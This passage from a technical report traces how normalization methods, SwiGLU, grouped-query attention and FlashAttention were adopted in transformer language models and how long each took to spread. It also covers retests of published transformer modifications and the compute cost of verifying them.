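Doubling all four numbers changes neither of the last two results. Adding 10 to each number doesn't change the layer normalization result either, but it changes the RMSNorm result to (0.66, 0.93, 1.02, 1.29).

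### Batch statistics for images, single-example statistics for text

A convolutional layer looks for the same feature at every location in an image, so *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) computed each feature's mean and variance over all locations in all the images of a batch. A batch of 32 images, each with a 28-by-28 grid of locations, gives 25,088 values per feature, enough for steady estimates.

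Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) added batch normalization to a version of Inception, Google's leading image classifier, which reached its previous accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. An ensemble of these networks had a top-5 error of 4.8% on the ImageNet test set, better than any previously published result. The lag from publication to first frontier use was therefore zero. By May 2018, most deep learning models used batch normalization by default, according to *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018).

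Batch normalization was harder to apply to text, especially in recurrent networks, which need separate statistics for each step of a sequence. If only two sentences in a batch have a sixtieth word, the statistics for that step come from two values. If a user enters a sentence longer than any in the training data, the network has no stored statistics for the extra steps. Ba, Kiros and Hinton described this problem in *Layer Normalization* (2016) and pointed out that batch normalization doesn't suit very large distributed models, which have to use small batches. Henry, Dachapally and colleagues noted in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) that even without a recurrent network, batch statistics fluctuate more during training for text than for images.

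Layer normalization avoids these problems because it normalizes each example independently of the others. Ioffe and Szegedy had known of methods that used statistics from a single example, but rejected them because these methods discard the overall size of the example's activations (the numbers a layer outputs). The layer normalization paper reports tests on six tasks, mostly with recurrent networks.

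In February 2017, *On the Origin of Deep Learning*, a review of the field's history, judged layer normalization less influential than batch normalization and apparently harder to implement. In June 2017, eleven months after the layer normalization paper, Vaswani and colleagues put it after every attention and feed-forward block in the transformer, so anyone who adopted the transformer got layer normalization with it. Layer normalization did not displace batch normalization in convolutional networks, where it works less well, according to *Batch Layer Normalization, A new normalization layer for CNNs and RNN* (2022).

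### From after each block to before it

The original transformer normalizes the sum of a block's input and output, an arrangement that researchers call post-norm. Pre-norm normalizes only the input to the block's function $F$:

$$\text{post-norm: } x_{l+1} = \mathrm{LN}\big(x_l + F(x_l)\big), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } x_{l+1} = x_l + F\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_l)\big).$$

Post-norm rescales the direct path through the network at every block, whereas pre-norm leaves $x_l$ unchanged on that path, as in a residual network. Pre-norm also adds one normalization after the last block to control the size of the final output.

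Pre-norm first spread through code. *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (2019) traces it to translation toolkits from 2017 and 2018. BERT still used post-norm in October 2018. OpenAI switched to pre-norm for GPT-2 in February 2019, according to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners GPT 2* (2025), a set of lecture slides on the GPT-2 paper.

A year later, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* that, in a simplified transformer, post-norm produces large gradients near the output layer at the start of training. Developers had been coping with this by using warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually from almost zero. In a German–English translation test, a post-norm model scored about 34 BLEU with 4,000 steps of warm-up and 8.45 without any. With 500 steps, it scored 31.16 at one maximum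 learning rate and 2.77 at twice that rate. Pre-norm models reached comparable scores without warm-up and trained faster.

A year after GPT-2 moved to pre-norm, Xiong and colleagues cited it as an example of a post-norm model, so even specialists could miss a change of this kind.

*A Survey of Transformers* (2021) reports that post-norm models usually perform better than pre-norm models if they finish training successfully. *TokenMixer-Large* (2026) reports the same trade-off in an industrial recommendation system, where post-norm gave better results but its gradients were prone to explode. Language model developers mostly chose pre-norm for its stability. Post-norm's instability gets worse with depth. It was manageable in the original transformer, which had six layers each in its encoder and decoder, but the largest GPT-2 had 48 layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based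 Language Models* (2024) reports that modern models consistently normalize before each block.

### RMSNorm, a small saving

In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (October 2019), Zhang and Sennrich proposed that layer normalization works because it rescales activations, and that subtracting the mean contributes little. Their method, RMSNorm, omits the subtraction. Across several kinds of network, it gave about the same quality as layer normalization and cut running time by 7 to 64%. In one recurrent translation model, 1,000 training steps took 665 seconds with layer normalization and 501 with RMSNorm. BLEU scores were 22.6 with layer normalization and 22.4 with RMSNorm on one test set, and 23.6 and 23.7 on another.

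Some of that saving came from inefficient software, so a lab with faster code had less to gain. In the same test, the TensorFlow version of layer normalization made the network 67% slower than with no normalization.

Google's T5 model appeared in the same month with almost the same simplification. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes a layer normalization that only rescales, and leaves measuring its effect to future work. The T5 team must have chosen it well before the RMSNorm paper came out, since the models took time to train. In November, *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) reported that removing the learned scale and shift did no harm on six of eight datasets. Three groups had simplified layer normalization at about the same time, so the idea can't have been hard to find.

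Gopher used RMSNorm 26 months after the RMSNorm paper was published, and LLaMA used it 40 months after. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) says that most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm.

Labs probably took longest to decide that RMSNorm was worth testing. It is faster than layer normalization, but its output is different, which changes how a model learns, so a lab has to train models to test it. A lab that didn't test it lost only a few percent in speed.

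Copying a successful model avoids much of that work. *TokenMixer-Large* cites Llama as the inspiration for switching to RMSNorm and removing bias terms from the network's matrix multiplications. Together, the two changes raised throughput by 8.4% with no loss of quality.

### Query-key normalization, a remedy for larger models

Attention scores are dot products of queries and keys, so they grow with the length of those vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the queries and keys both double in length, the scores become 12, 8 and 4, and the top token gets 98% of the weight. Gradients through the softmax are then close to zero, which makes it hard for training to correct a bad choice.

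Henry and colleagues divided each query and key by its length and multiplied the result by a learned number $g$:

$$\text{score} = g\,\frac{q\cdot k}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert}$$

The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so the vectors can grow without affecting the score. Recent models usually apply RMSNorm to the queries and keys instead. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives the formula for this version.

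The October 2020 paper was about translation between languages with little training data. Its five datasets had between 10,000 and 214,000 examples, its models had at most about 48 million parameters, and the average gain was 0.93 BLEU. Henry and colleagues planned to check later whether the benefit would disappear with more data. In November 2021, *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* called the improvements "not dramatic" and said the method still needed testing on larger datasets.

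In February 2023, Google used the method for a different reason in ViT-22B, an image model with 22 billion parameters. According to *SwiftQK* (2026), attention scores need more stabilizing as models and inputs grow. Open language models later adopted the method, including OLMo 2 and, in April 2025, Qwen3.

| Technique | First described | Used in | Public by | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
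| Batch normalization | February 2015 | Inception | February 2015 | 0 |
| | | residual networks | December 2015 | 10 |
| Layer normalization | July 2016 | transformer | June 2017 | 11 |
| Pre-norm transformer | 2017 or 2018 | GPT-2 | February 2019 | at most 20 |
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | T5 (near-identical form) | October 2019 | 0 |
| | | Gopher | December 2021 | 26 |
| | | LLaMA | February 2023 | 40 |
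| Query-key normalization | October 2020 | ViT-22B | February 2023 | 28 |
| | | Qwen3 | April 2025 | 54 |

The work of adding query-key normalization can't explain most of the 54 months. Raschka shows that it takes two extra RMSNorm layers and a couple of lines in the attention code. It can be harder in a large distributed system. Some models compute one normalization factor across all attention heads, so if the heads are on different chips, the chips have to exchange data first. It is also harder with multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed vector instead of the full keys that ordinary query-key normalization acts on. Moonshot's Kimi K2, which uses this form of attention, relied on its MuonClip optimizer to limit attention scores.

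The better explanation is that few labs needed the method in 2020. It slightly improved translation in small models, but in very large ones it reduced the risk of losing the training run, which matters far more than a few percent of speed. Pre-norm also spread as models got deeper. But labs didn't adopt the method as soon as they needed it, since more than two years passed between ViT-22B and Qwen3. They also had other remedies for instability, such as lower learning rates.

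There is little public evidence for the benefit. The best ablation Raschka could find comes from OLMo 2, whose developers added query-key normalization and moved the other normalization layers at the same time. Their loss curve had fewer spikes, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### What models use in 2026

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* has 93 fact sheets for models released between January and late November 2026. Raschka explains that RMSNorm rarely appears on them because it has become standard. Query-key normalization appears by name on 29, including the sheet for Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. The true number is probably higher, since the Qwen3.5 sheet doesn't list normalization even though Qwen3.5 took over the attention design of Qwen3-Next, which used a variant of the method. Some sheets cover different sizes or fine-tuned versions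 of the same model, so the 93 sheets don't represent 93 separate decisions.

The placement of normalization layers is less settled. At least seven sheets describe models that normalize both before and after each block, including Google's Gemma 4 31B. OLMo 2 normalizes a block's output before adding it to the direct path. *NormFormer* (2021) had already proposed extra normalization inside each layer because gradients in pre-norm models are much larger in early layers than in later ones, roughly the reverse of the problem in post-norm models.

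Some developers have moved away from query-key normalization. Cohere dropped it from Tiny Aya because it could interact badly with long inputs, according to Raschka. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (November 2026) identifies a more basic drawback. Normalization makes a key identical to the same key tripled in length, so the model can't use length to mark a token as important. Ioffe and Szegedy made much the same objection to single-example statistics in 2015. One 594-billion-parameter model from November 2026 instead clips the queries and keys, which limits the longest vectors without making all of them the same length.

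*Bug or Feature²* notes that standard vision transformers and many image generators still use layer normalization, although Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX apply RMSNorm to queries and keys.

A few researchers have tried to remove normalization altogether. Zhang and Sennrich mention a 2019 method that stabilizes residual networks through careful starting weights, but it requires changes to how every layer starts. Dynamic Tanh, from March 2025, is easier to install. It replaces each normalization layer with

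$$y = \gamma\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned number and $\tanh$ squashes its input to between −1 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the vector (5, 11, 13, 19) becomes (0.46, 0.80, 0.86, 0.96). Each number needs only its own value, so the chip doesn't have to compute an average first.

None of the 93 fact sheets mentions Dynamic Tanh. The sheets omit many details, but a large model without normalization would be unusual enough to mention, so the method has probably not reached the leading open models. Labs have little incentive to adopt it, because RMSNorm already takes little compute and removing it would put an expensive training run at risk for a small saving.

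### Adoption before explanation

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the success of batch normalization to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", the change in later layers' inputs as earlier layers learn. Later layers have to keep readjusting to this change, so fixing the mean and variance of their inputs should make learning easier. This account was widely accepted for three years, though Santurkar and colleagues found little concrete evidence for it.

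"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" (2018) tested whether batch normalization works by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. The experiment made the inputs shift again by adding random noise after each batch normalization layer, with a different mean and variance at every training step. The noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization and much better than one with no normalization, even though its inputs were less stable than those of the unnormalized network. The same noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all.

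In a second test, "How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" (2018) measured how much a layer's gradient changed when the layers before it updated. Batch normalization often increased this change. The paper proposed instead that batch normalization smooths the loss, so that a gradient computed at one point remains a good guide after a larger step. Other normalization methods had a similar effect, including some that made the shift in layer inputs worse.

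In the same month, *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offered a different explanation, that batch normalization helps because training can adjust the length and direction of the weights separately. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) proposed yet another, a decade after the technique appeared.

The missing explanation did not delay adoption, because labs could see for themselves that training was faster. Ba and colleagues presented layer normalization as another way to reduce covariate shift. That explanation was doubtful, but the method worked well enough to become part of the transformer.

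## Why most published transformer changes were not adopted, 2017 to 2025

RMSNorm and query-key normalization took years to spread, but most published changes to the transformer never did. In early 2021 the best-known language models still used nearly the same design as the 2017 transformer, although researchers had proposed dozens of improvements and reported a gain for each. Retests mostly suggest that the gains did not hold up outside the original experiments, rather than that labs overlooked good ideas, though a retest can also fail to show a gain from a technique that works.

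### Fifty-one variants in one codebase

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues reimplemented many of these changes in a single Google codebase. Their baseline was a transformer with 223 million parameters. They changed one thing at a time, kept either the parameter count or the amount of arithmetic roughly constant, and trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each variant on language understanding, summarization and question answering.

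The results cover 51 variants, some of which are only different depths or ways of sharing weights. Fifteen finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline. These are some of the results, with scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests:

| Variant | Final loss | Training steps per second | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.838 | 3.50 | 71.7 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 3.53 | 76.0 |
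| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 3.68 | 75.5 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.758 | 3.18 | 75.4 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 1.821 | 2.24 | 76.8 |
| Transparent attention | 1.874 | 3.33 | 54.3 |
| Universal Transformer | 2.053 | 0.88 | 70.1 |

Five of the fifteen changes were gated activations such as SwiGLU. Three had far more parameters than the baseline, including the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 billion parameters. Another five lowered the loss by about 0.01 or less. The other two were RMSNorm and the mixture of softmaxes, which trained more than a third slower.

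Narang and colleagues checked whether coding errors or poor tuning could explain their results. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two did better than the first attempt, and the best still had a higher loss than the baseline. They concluded that many changes to the transformer don't carry over to other code and tasks. But tuning one technique is weak evidence that tuning wouldn't help the others, and the optimizer retests showed how much tuning can change a ranking.

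Several of the successful variants, including SwiGLU, came from the same codebase as the retest. SwiGLU's inventor, Noam Shazeer, also co-wrote the retest. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether SwiGLU would help in another lab's code.

### Newer techniques, and two doubtful rejections

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, ran a similar experiment at Tencent. They compared 19 newer changes with a 1.2-billion-parameter baseline by average accuracy on 12 tests. Three baseline runs that differed only in random seed, which sets the starting weights and data order, had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. Six changes beat the baseline by more than twice that, seven were within the noise, and six were worse.

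With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance of at least one false positive. Only two changes, Softpick and HybridNorm, passed a stricter threshold that corrects for this. Softpick sets small attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm uses pre-norm for attention and post-norm for the feed-forward block. At three billion parameters, HybridNorm's training collapsed with all three random seeds.

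The strict threshold also excluded query-key normalization, which many open models use. It gained 0.5 points at the smaller size and came second among the ten models that finished training at the larger one. Hyper-connections lowered accuracy by two points and then failed to train at three billion parameters, yet DeepSeek-V4 uses a constrained version of them. Tencent's code could reproduce only part of the original design, so the failure may be due more to the simplification than to the idea.

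Loss alone would have been a poor guide to task performance. Replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid raised validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 points. In Google's test, a model with transparent attention had a loss close to the baseline's but scored 17 points lower on SuperGLUE.

### Rankings that change with size

Both retests compared most of their variants at a single size. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. These are the losses for four designs, arranged by the size of the matching plain transformer:

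| Design | 16 million | 60 million | 223 million | 738 million | 2.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Gated activation (GeGLU) | 2.35 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, performed slightly better than the standard transformer at the smallest size but clearly worse at the largest. The Performer, which approximates attention to save computation on long texts, was worse at every size and improved little as it got larger. Tay and colleagues advised against using a design that drastically changes attention for an expensive training run.

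The gated activation's lead in loss also disappeared at the largest size. Part of its lead at the smallest size came from having more parameters, 26 million compared with 16 million. At 2.9 billion parameters, the gated model still scored higher on SuperGLUE, 82.9 to 81.5. But a lab that looked only at the loss could reasonably have dropped it.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each technique reduced the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most of the individual components tested reduced it by less than half. The paper also compared a modern transformer with one that lacked its newer activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Both improved at nearly the same rate as compute increased, so the combined gain from those components stayed about constant.

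The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it reached 352× by 2023, even for a transformer without the newer components. They attribute another 3.7× to following DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which found that developers had been training models too large on too little text. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain they reconstruct, and all the other changes together contribute 2.6×.

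These figures rest on a long extrapolation from transformers with at most 29 million parameters. The constant gain from newer components is also hard to reconcile with the fact that the gated activation's lead disappears at a hundred times that size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that progress has favoured large models partly because labs were scaling up, so researchers developed algorithms for large scales.

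If gains can grow with size, a lab that screens ideas on small models will drop some that would have paid off later.

The gains from different changes also overlap. Multiplying the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured separately predicts a 21.7× improvement over the LSTM, but the combined model achieved only 7.9×. A change that clearly helps an old baseline may therefore add little to a frontier lab's model, which usually includes several other changes already.

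### SwiGLU, 26 months to PaLM

Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. The usual version multiplies the token's vector $x$ by one table of weights, sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second table. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed several gated versions based on a layer from 2016. In SwiGLU, the block computes

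$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW) \odot xV\big)\,W_2, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = z\,\sigma(z).$$

The block computes two lists from $x$, $xV$ and $\text{Swish}(xW)$, and multiplies them element by element, so the second list scales the first. Suppose an element of $xV$ is 3. If the matching element of $xW$ is 2, Swish gives 1.76 and the product is 5.28. If it is −4, Swish gives −0.07 and the product is −0.22.

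SwiGLU uses three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the width of the block from 3,072 to 2,048 to compare models with the same number of parameters. The loss fell from 1.677 to 1.636. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited the result to "divine benevolence".

*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the success of gated activations like SwiGLU as poorly understood, so a lab has to test them to know whether they help.

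Testing a change is easy. In short runs by Narang and colleagues, SwiGLU lowered the loss by 0.055, eleven times the baseline's standard deviation, so comparing one run with SwiGLU to one without it would have revealed the gain. RMSNorm lowered the loss by 0.015, only three times the standard deviation, so a lab would want several runs to confirm the gain.

According to *Transformer models*, Google's PaLM used SwiGLU in April 2022, 26 months after the SwiGLU paper. Slow spread of the idea can't explain much of that delay, since Shazeer, who wrote the paper, worked at Google and is one of PaLM's authors. The small-scale retest was also out by February 2021. Google probably spent the next 14 months on larger tests, engineering, waiting for a training run and the training itself.

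After PaLM, developers adopted SwiGLU by copying earlier models. Touvron and colleagues credit PaLM for LLaMA's use of SwiGLU, and *TinyLlama* (2024) credits Llama. By May 2024, SwiGLU was the most widely used gated activation in recent language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024).

### Grouped-query attention, two months to Llama 2

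When a model generates text, it reloads the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens for each new one, which takes much of the time. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) introduced multi-query attention, which reduces that load by sharing one set of keys and values among all heads, but can lower quality. In *GQA* (2023), Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues also found it unstable. Several models they trained from scratch with it had frequent spikes in loss and failed as soon as fine-tuning on long inputs began.

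Their remedy, grouped-query attention, divides the heads into groups that each share one set. TinyLlama has 32 heads in four groups, so it stores an eighth as many keys and values. Ainslie and colleagues compared three versions of an 11-billion-parameter-class T5 model, T5 XXL:

| Attention | Seconds per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for every head | 1.51 | 47.2 |
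| Eight groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| One shared set | 0.24 | 46.6 |

"GQA: Training Generalized Multi-Query Transformer Models from Multi-Head Checkpoints" made faster versions of an existing model by averaging the key and value weights within each group of attention heads, then continuing training for 5% of the original steps. A lab can therefore test grouped-query attention on a large model it already has, without waiting for the next pretraining run.

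Ainslie and colleagues published their paper on grouped-query attention in May 2023. Meta released Llama 2 in July (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), and *Introducing Bode* (2024) describes grouped-query attention as that model's main architectural change. The earlier 65-billion-parameter LLaMA took three weeks to train, so a run of similar size would have left Meta little more than a month for everything else. Meta may have started work before the paper came out. Ainslie and colleagues note that Markus Rabe had independently developed the same method and published code for it.

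The lag is 44 months if counted instead from the publication of multi-query attention. Researchers spent much of that time looking for a version without the drawbacks, as breeders did with hybrid corn before the double cross.

### Do learning changes wait longer?

An exact speedup makes a computation faster without changing its result. A lab can check one without a full training run, so exact speedups should spread faster than changes to how a model learns. Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 classifies 13 as exact speedups. Nine of the 36 took a negligible amount of computation to develop, and eight of those nine are exact speedups.

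Experiments that take few operations in total can still need a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, the experiments on sequence parallelism, which divides work between processors, used over 200 times as much processing capacity as those on SwiGLU.

Barnett's dates give the age of LLaMA's main components when the model appeared in February 2023:

| Component | Kind | First described | Age in months |
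|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | learning change | November 2017 | 63 |
| RMSNorm | learning change | October 2019 | 40 |
| SwiGLU | learning change | February 2020 | 36 |
| Rotary embeddings | learning change | February 2021 | 25 |
| Memory-efficient attention | exact speedup | December 2021 | 15 |
| Chinchilla scaling | learning change | March 2022 | 11 |
| Sequence parallelism and selective recomputation | exact speedup | May 2022 | 10 |
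| FlashAttention (backward pass) | exact speedup | May 2022 | 9 |

Barnett dates rotary embeddings to before the April 2021 preprint, which is why they are 25 months old here and not 22.

The three exact speedups are generally younger than the other five techniques. If age were unrelated to kind, the chance of the speedups having a total age rank this low or lower would be about 4% (2 of 56 possible arrangements). But this result depends on which techniques are included. LLaMA's training code also split the model across processors, and Barnett dates tensor parallelism, a standard way of doing so, to September 2019. Adding that 41-month-old speedup raises the chance to 14%.

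DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, does not fit this pattern. It used multi-token prediction, a learning change from another lab that was eight months old. Its exact speedups included a 13-month-old pipeline method, a 63-month-old memory-saving method, and a way of programming graphics processors that was almost eleven years old (February 2014).

Lag measured to a single adoption date is just the paper's age on that date, which is a poor measure of how long a technique waited to be adopted. AdamW was 63 months old when LLaMA used it because nothing had displaced it, and BERT had used it within a year of publication. RMSNorm and SwiGLU had each reached a Google or DeepMind model after 26 months, and DeepMind's Chinchilla model came out with the paper on Chinchilla scaling. The catalogue also leaves out every idea that the developers rejected.

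A better test would record which techniques were used in each of many models. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) did this for the ten largest documented language models of the time. Adoption dates would show when labs other than Meta took up a technique, and which labs did not.

### What verification costs

The published runs allow a rough estimate of the compute needed to test one learning change for a model like the largest LLaMA. Suppose a lab trains three models with the change and three without at each of the two sizes that Tencent used, then one with and one without at 6.7 billion parameters, using 20 tokens per parameter. The estimate uses the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

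| Parameters | Tokens per run | Runs | Total operations | Time with all runs in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 23 billion | 6 | 1.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 16 hours |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | 6 | 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 3 days |
| 6.7 billion | 134 billion | 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | under 2 days |

The last of these times is an estimate based on 256 processors per run at the speed Meta reported for LLaMA. The whole series takes less than six days and about 3% of the compute used for LLaMA's final run. A larger frontier model would need more steps in the series.

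Testing one change therefore takes little compute, but most changes fail. Testing 50 candidates at every model size would take more than one and a half times as much compute as the final run. Running each candidate once at 1.2 billion parameters and continuing with only the best five would take less than a fifth as much compute as the final run, but it risks dropping techniques that help only in larger models.

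Even thorough tests on smaller models can miss a problem that appears only at full size. LLaMA's largest training run took roughly a million GPU-hours on 2,048 GPUs. A change that cut this by 5% would save about 50,000 GPU-hours. But if a failure meant repeating the whole run, the change would save computing time on average only if it raised the chance of failure by less than about 5 percentage points.

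Many failures would waste less compute, because a lab can stop a run that is visibly breaking down. Training with HybridNorm collapsed within the first 3,500 of at least 44,000 steps. Sigmoid attention damaged a model's abilities while the loss looked almost normal. A design that fails this way could waste much more of the run unless the lab tests those abilities during training.

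## FlashAttention and other exact speedups, 2022 to 2026

An exact speedup doesn't need the days of trial runs that a change to how a model learns does. The best-known example is FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention that Stanford's Hazy Research group published in May 2022. Meta used part of it to train LLaMA, released nine months later. PyTorch, the software library that many researchers use to build and train networks, added it ten months after publication.

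### Why attention was slow

Attention compares every token in a text with every other token. For $N$ tokens, each head computes

$$S = QK^\top, \qquad P = \mathrm{softmax}(S), \qquad O = PV.$$

The tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$ each hold one vector of $d$ numbers per token, but $S$ and $P$ have $N$ rows and $N$ columns, where $N$ is the number of tokens. In GPT-2, $N$ is 1,024 and $d$ is 64, so $Q$ holds about 65,000 numbers and $S$ holds over a million. Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the size of $S$.

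Moving these numbers takes longer than calculating them. NVIDIA's A100 processor has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory, which transfers up to 2 terabytes per second. Each of its 108 processing units has 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory, which is about ten times as fast. Standard code writes $S$ to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes $P$, and reads $P$ back to multiply it by $V$.

### Tiles, a running softmax and recomputation

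*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) keeps $S$ and $P$ out of main memory. It copies a block of keys and values into on-chip memory and goes through the queries block by block. For each pair of blocks, it computes a tile of $S$, applies the softmax, multiplies by the values, adds the result to the output and discards the tile.

The difficulty is that softmax divides each exponential by the sum over the whole row, which the program doesn't know until the last block. It also has to subtract the row's largest score first, because the exponential of a score of 89 or more is too large for the usual number formats. The running softmax solves both problems by keeping the largest score so far, $m$, and the sum so far, $\ell$. When block $j$ arrives with scores $s_i$ and values $v_i$, the program computes

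$$\begin{aligned}
m_j &= \max\big(m_{j-1},\ \max_i s_i\big) \\
\ell_j &= e^{m_{j-1}-m_j}\,\ell_{j-1} + \sum_i e^{s_i-m_j} \\
o_j &= e^{m_{j-1}-m_j}\,o_{j-1} + \sum_i e^{s_i-m_j}\,v_i
\end{aligned}$$

The factor $e^{m_{j-1}-m_j}$ corrects the earlier totals, which used the previous maximum. After the last block, the output is $o/\ell$. The original FlashAttention divided by $\ell$ after every block, and FlashAttention-2 moved the division to the end.

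Suppose one query has scores of 1 and 2 in the first block, with values 10 and 20, and scores of 3 and 1 in the second, with values 30 and 40.

| Step | $m$ | $\ell$ | $o$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 2 | 1.368 | 23.68 |
| First block, rescaled by $e^{2-3}$ | 3 | 0.503 | 8.71 |
| Added by the second block | 3 | 1.135 | 35.41 |
| Total | 3 | 1.639 | 44.12 |

The output is 44.12/1.639, or about 26.9. An ordinary softmax over all four scores gives weights of 0.083, 0.225, 0.610 and 0.083, which produce the same output.

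To compute gradients, training needs $P$ again. FlashAttention saves only $m$ and $\ell$ for each row and rebuilds each tile from the queries and keys. This adds arithmetic but saves much more time on memory transfers, as Dao and colleagues measured for attention in a medium-sized GPT-2, including the backward pass:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
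| Main-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

Attention's memory use now grows in proportion to $N$, but the traffic still grows with $N^2$, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes. FlashAttention transfers on the order of $N^2d^2/M$ numbers, where $M$ is the number that fit in on-chip memory. With $d = 64$ and $M$ around 50,000, that is about a twelfth of $N^2$, close to the ninefold drop in the table.

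Attention is only part of training, so the overall speedup was smaller. On eight A100s, the small GPT-2 trained in 2.7 days with FlashAttention, 4.7 days with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM code and 9.5 days with Hugging Face's widely used version. All three models predicted text equally well. FlashAttention also used up to 20 times less memory than other exact methods, which made it practical to train on longer inputs, a learning change rather than an exact speedup. With inputs four times as long, the small GPT-2 trained in 3.6 days and predicted text better.

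### From a speed contest to PyTorch

FlashAttention's first public test outside the paper was MLPerf, an industry contest that measures how quickly a system can train a model to a set accuracy. MLCommons (2022), which runs the contest, released the results on 29 June, a month after the paper, and named Hazy Research among the first-time entrants. *FlashAttention adoption*, a list the developers compiled about six months after FlashAttention's release, describes the entry as the fastest BERT training on cloud machines in that round.

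In November 2022, Affaticati, Doomra and colleagues reported training BERT in under two minutes on 16 cloud machines in *Azure Collaborates with Hazy Research and NVIDIA to Achieve Unmatched MLPerf Results*. In the same round, NVIDIA used a new attention program inspired by FlashAttention, which improved training time by 8% according to its *Leading MLPerf Training 2.1 with Full Stack Optimizations for AI*. This gain is better evidence than a win by FlashAttention's inventors, because NVIDIA's code was already highly tuned.

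By then Megatron-LM and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX had also added FlashAttention. Meta adopted it through xFormers, its open library of transformer components. xFormers added its own memory-saving attention code in September 2022, according to its *Changelog*, and a release on 10 November let users combine that code with FlashAttention's backward pass. Touvron and colleagues describe what appears to be the same combination in LLaMA's training code. If Meta waited for the November release, it finished training LLaMA and published it within about three and a half months, though its researchers could have used the code earlier.

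PyTorch (2023) announced version 2.0 of the library on 15 March 2023. Its new attention function runs whichever of several programs, including FlashAttention, is fastest for the user's hardware and inputs. Users previously had to install separate packages. In PyTorch's *Accelerating Large Language Models with Accelerated Transformers*, selecting FlashAttention cut the training time of a small GPT model from about 143 to 113 milliseconds per batch.

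Once a program calls this function, its owner can get later improvements by upgrading the library. FlashAttention-2 came out in July 2023. xFormers made it the default in August, and PyTorch (2024) announced its inclusion in January 2024, six months after the paper. The new version was about twice as fast, and users didn't have to change their models.

A library can't silently replace a technique with one that changes how models learn. If PyTorch swapped layer normalization for RMSNorm this way, it would alter every model that used the function and break many that were already trained.

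### What a lab has to check

A lab can test an exact speedup in minutes by feeding the same random numbers to the old and new programs, comparing the outputs and gradients, and timing both. *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n²) Memory* (Rabe and Staats, 2021) describes an earlier method that also computes exact attention. Its results were within $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ of the standard version's on random inputs 16,384 tokens long. Rabe and Staats also trained a translation model with each version, reaching accuracies of 62.69% and 62.59%.

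Labs also have almost no need to wait for a new training run. They can switch to the faster program partway through pretraining, or in a model already serving users, because the parameters keep the same meaning.

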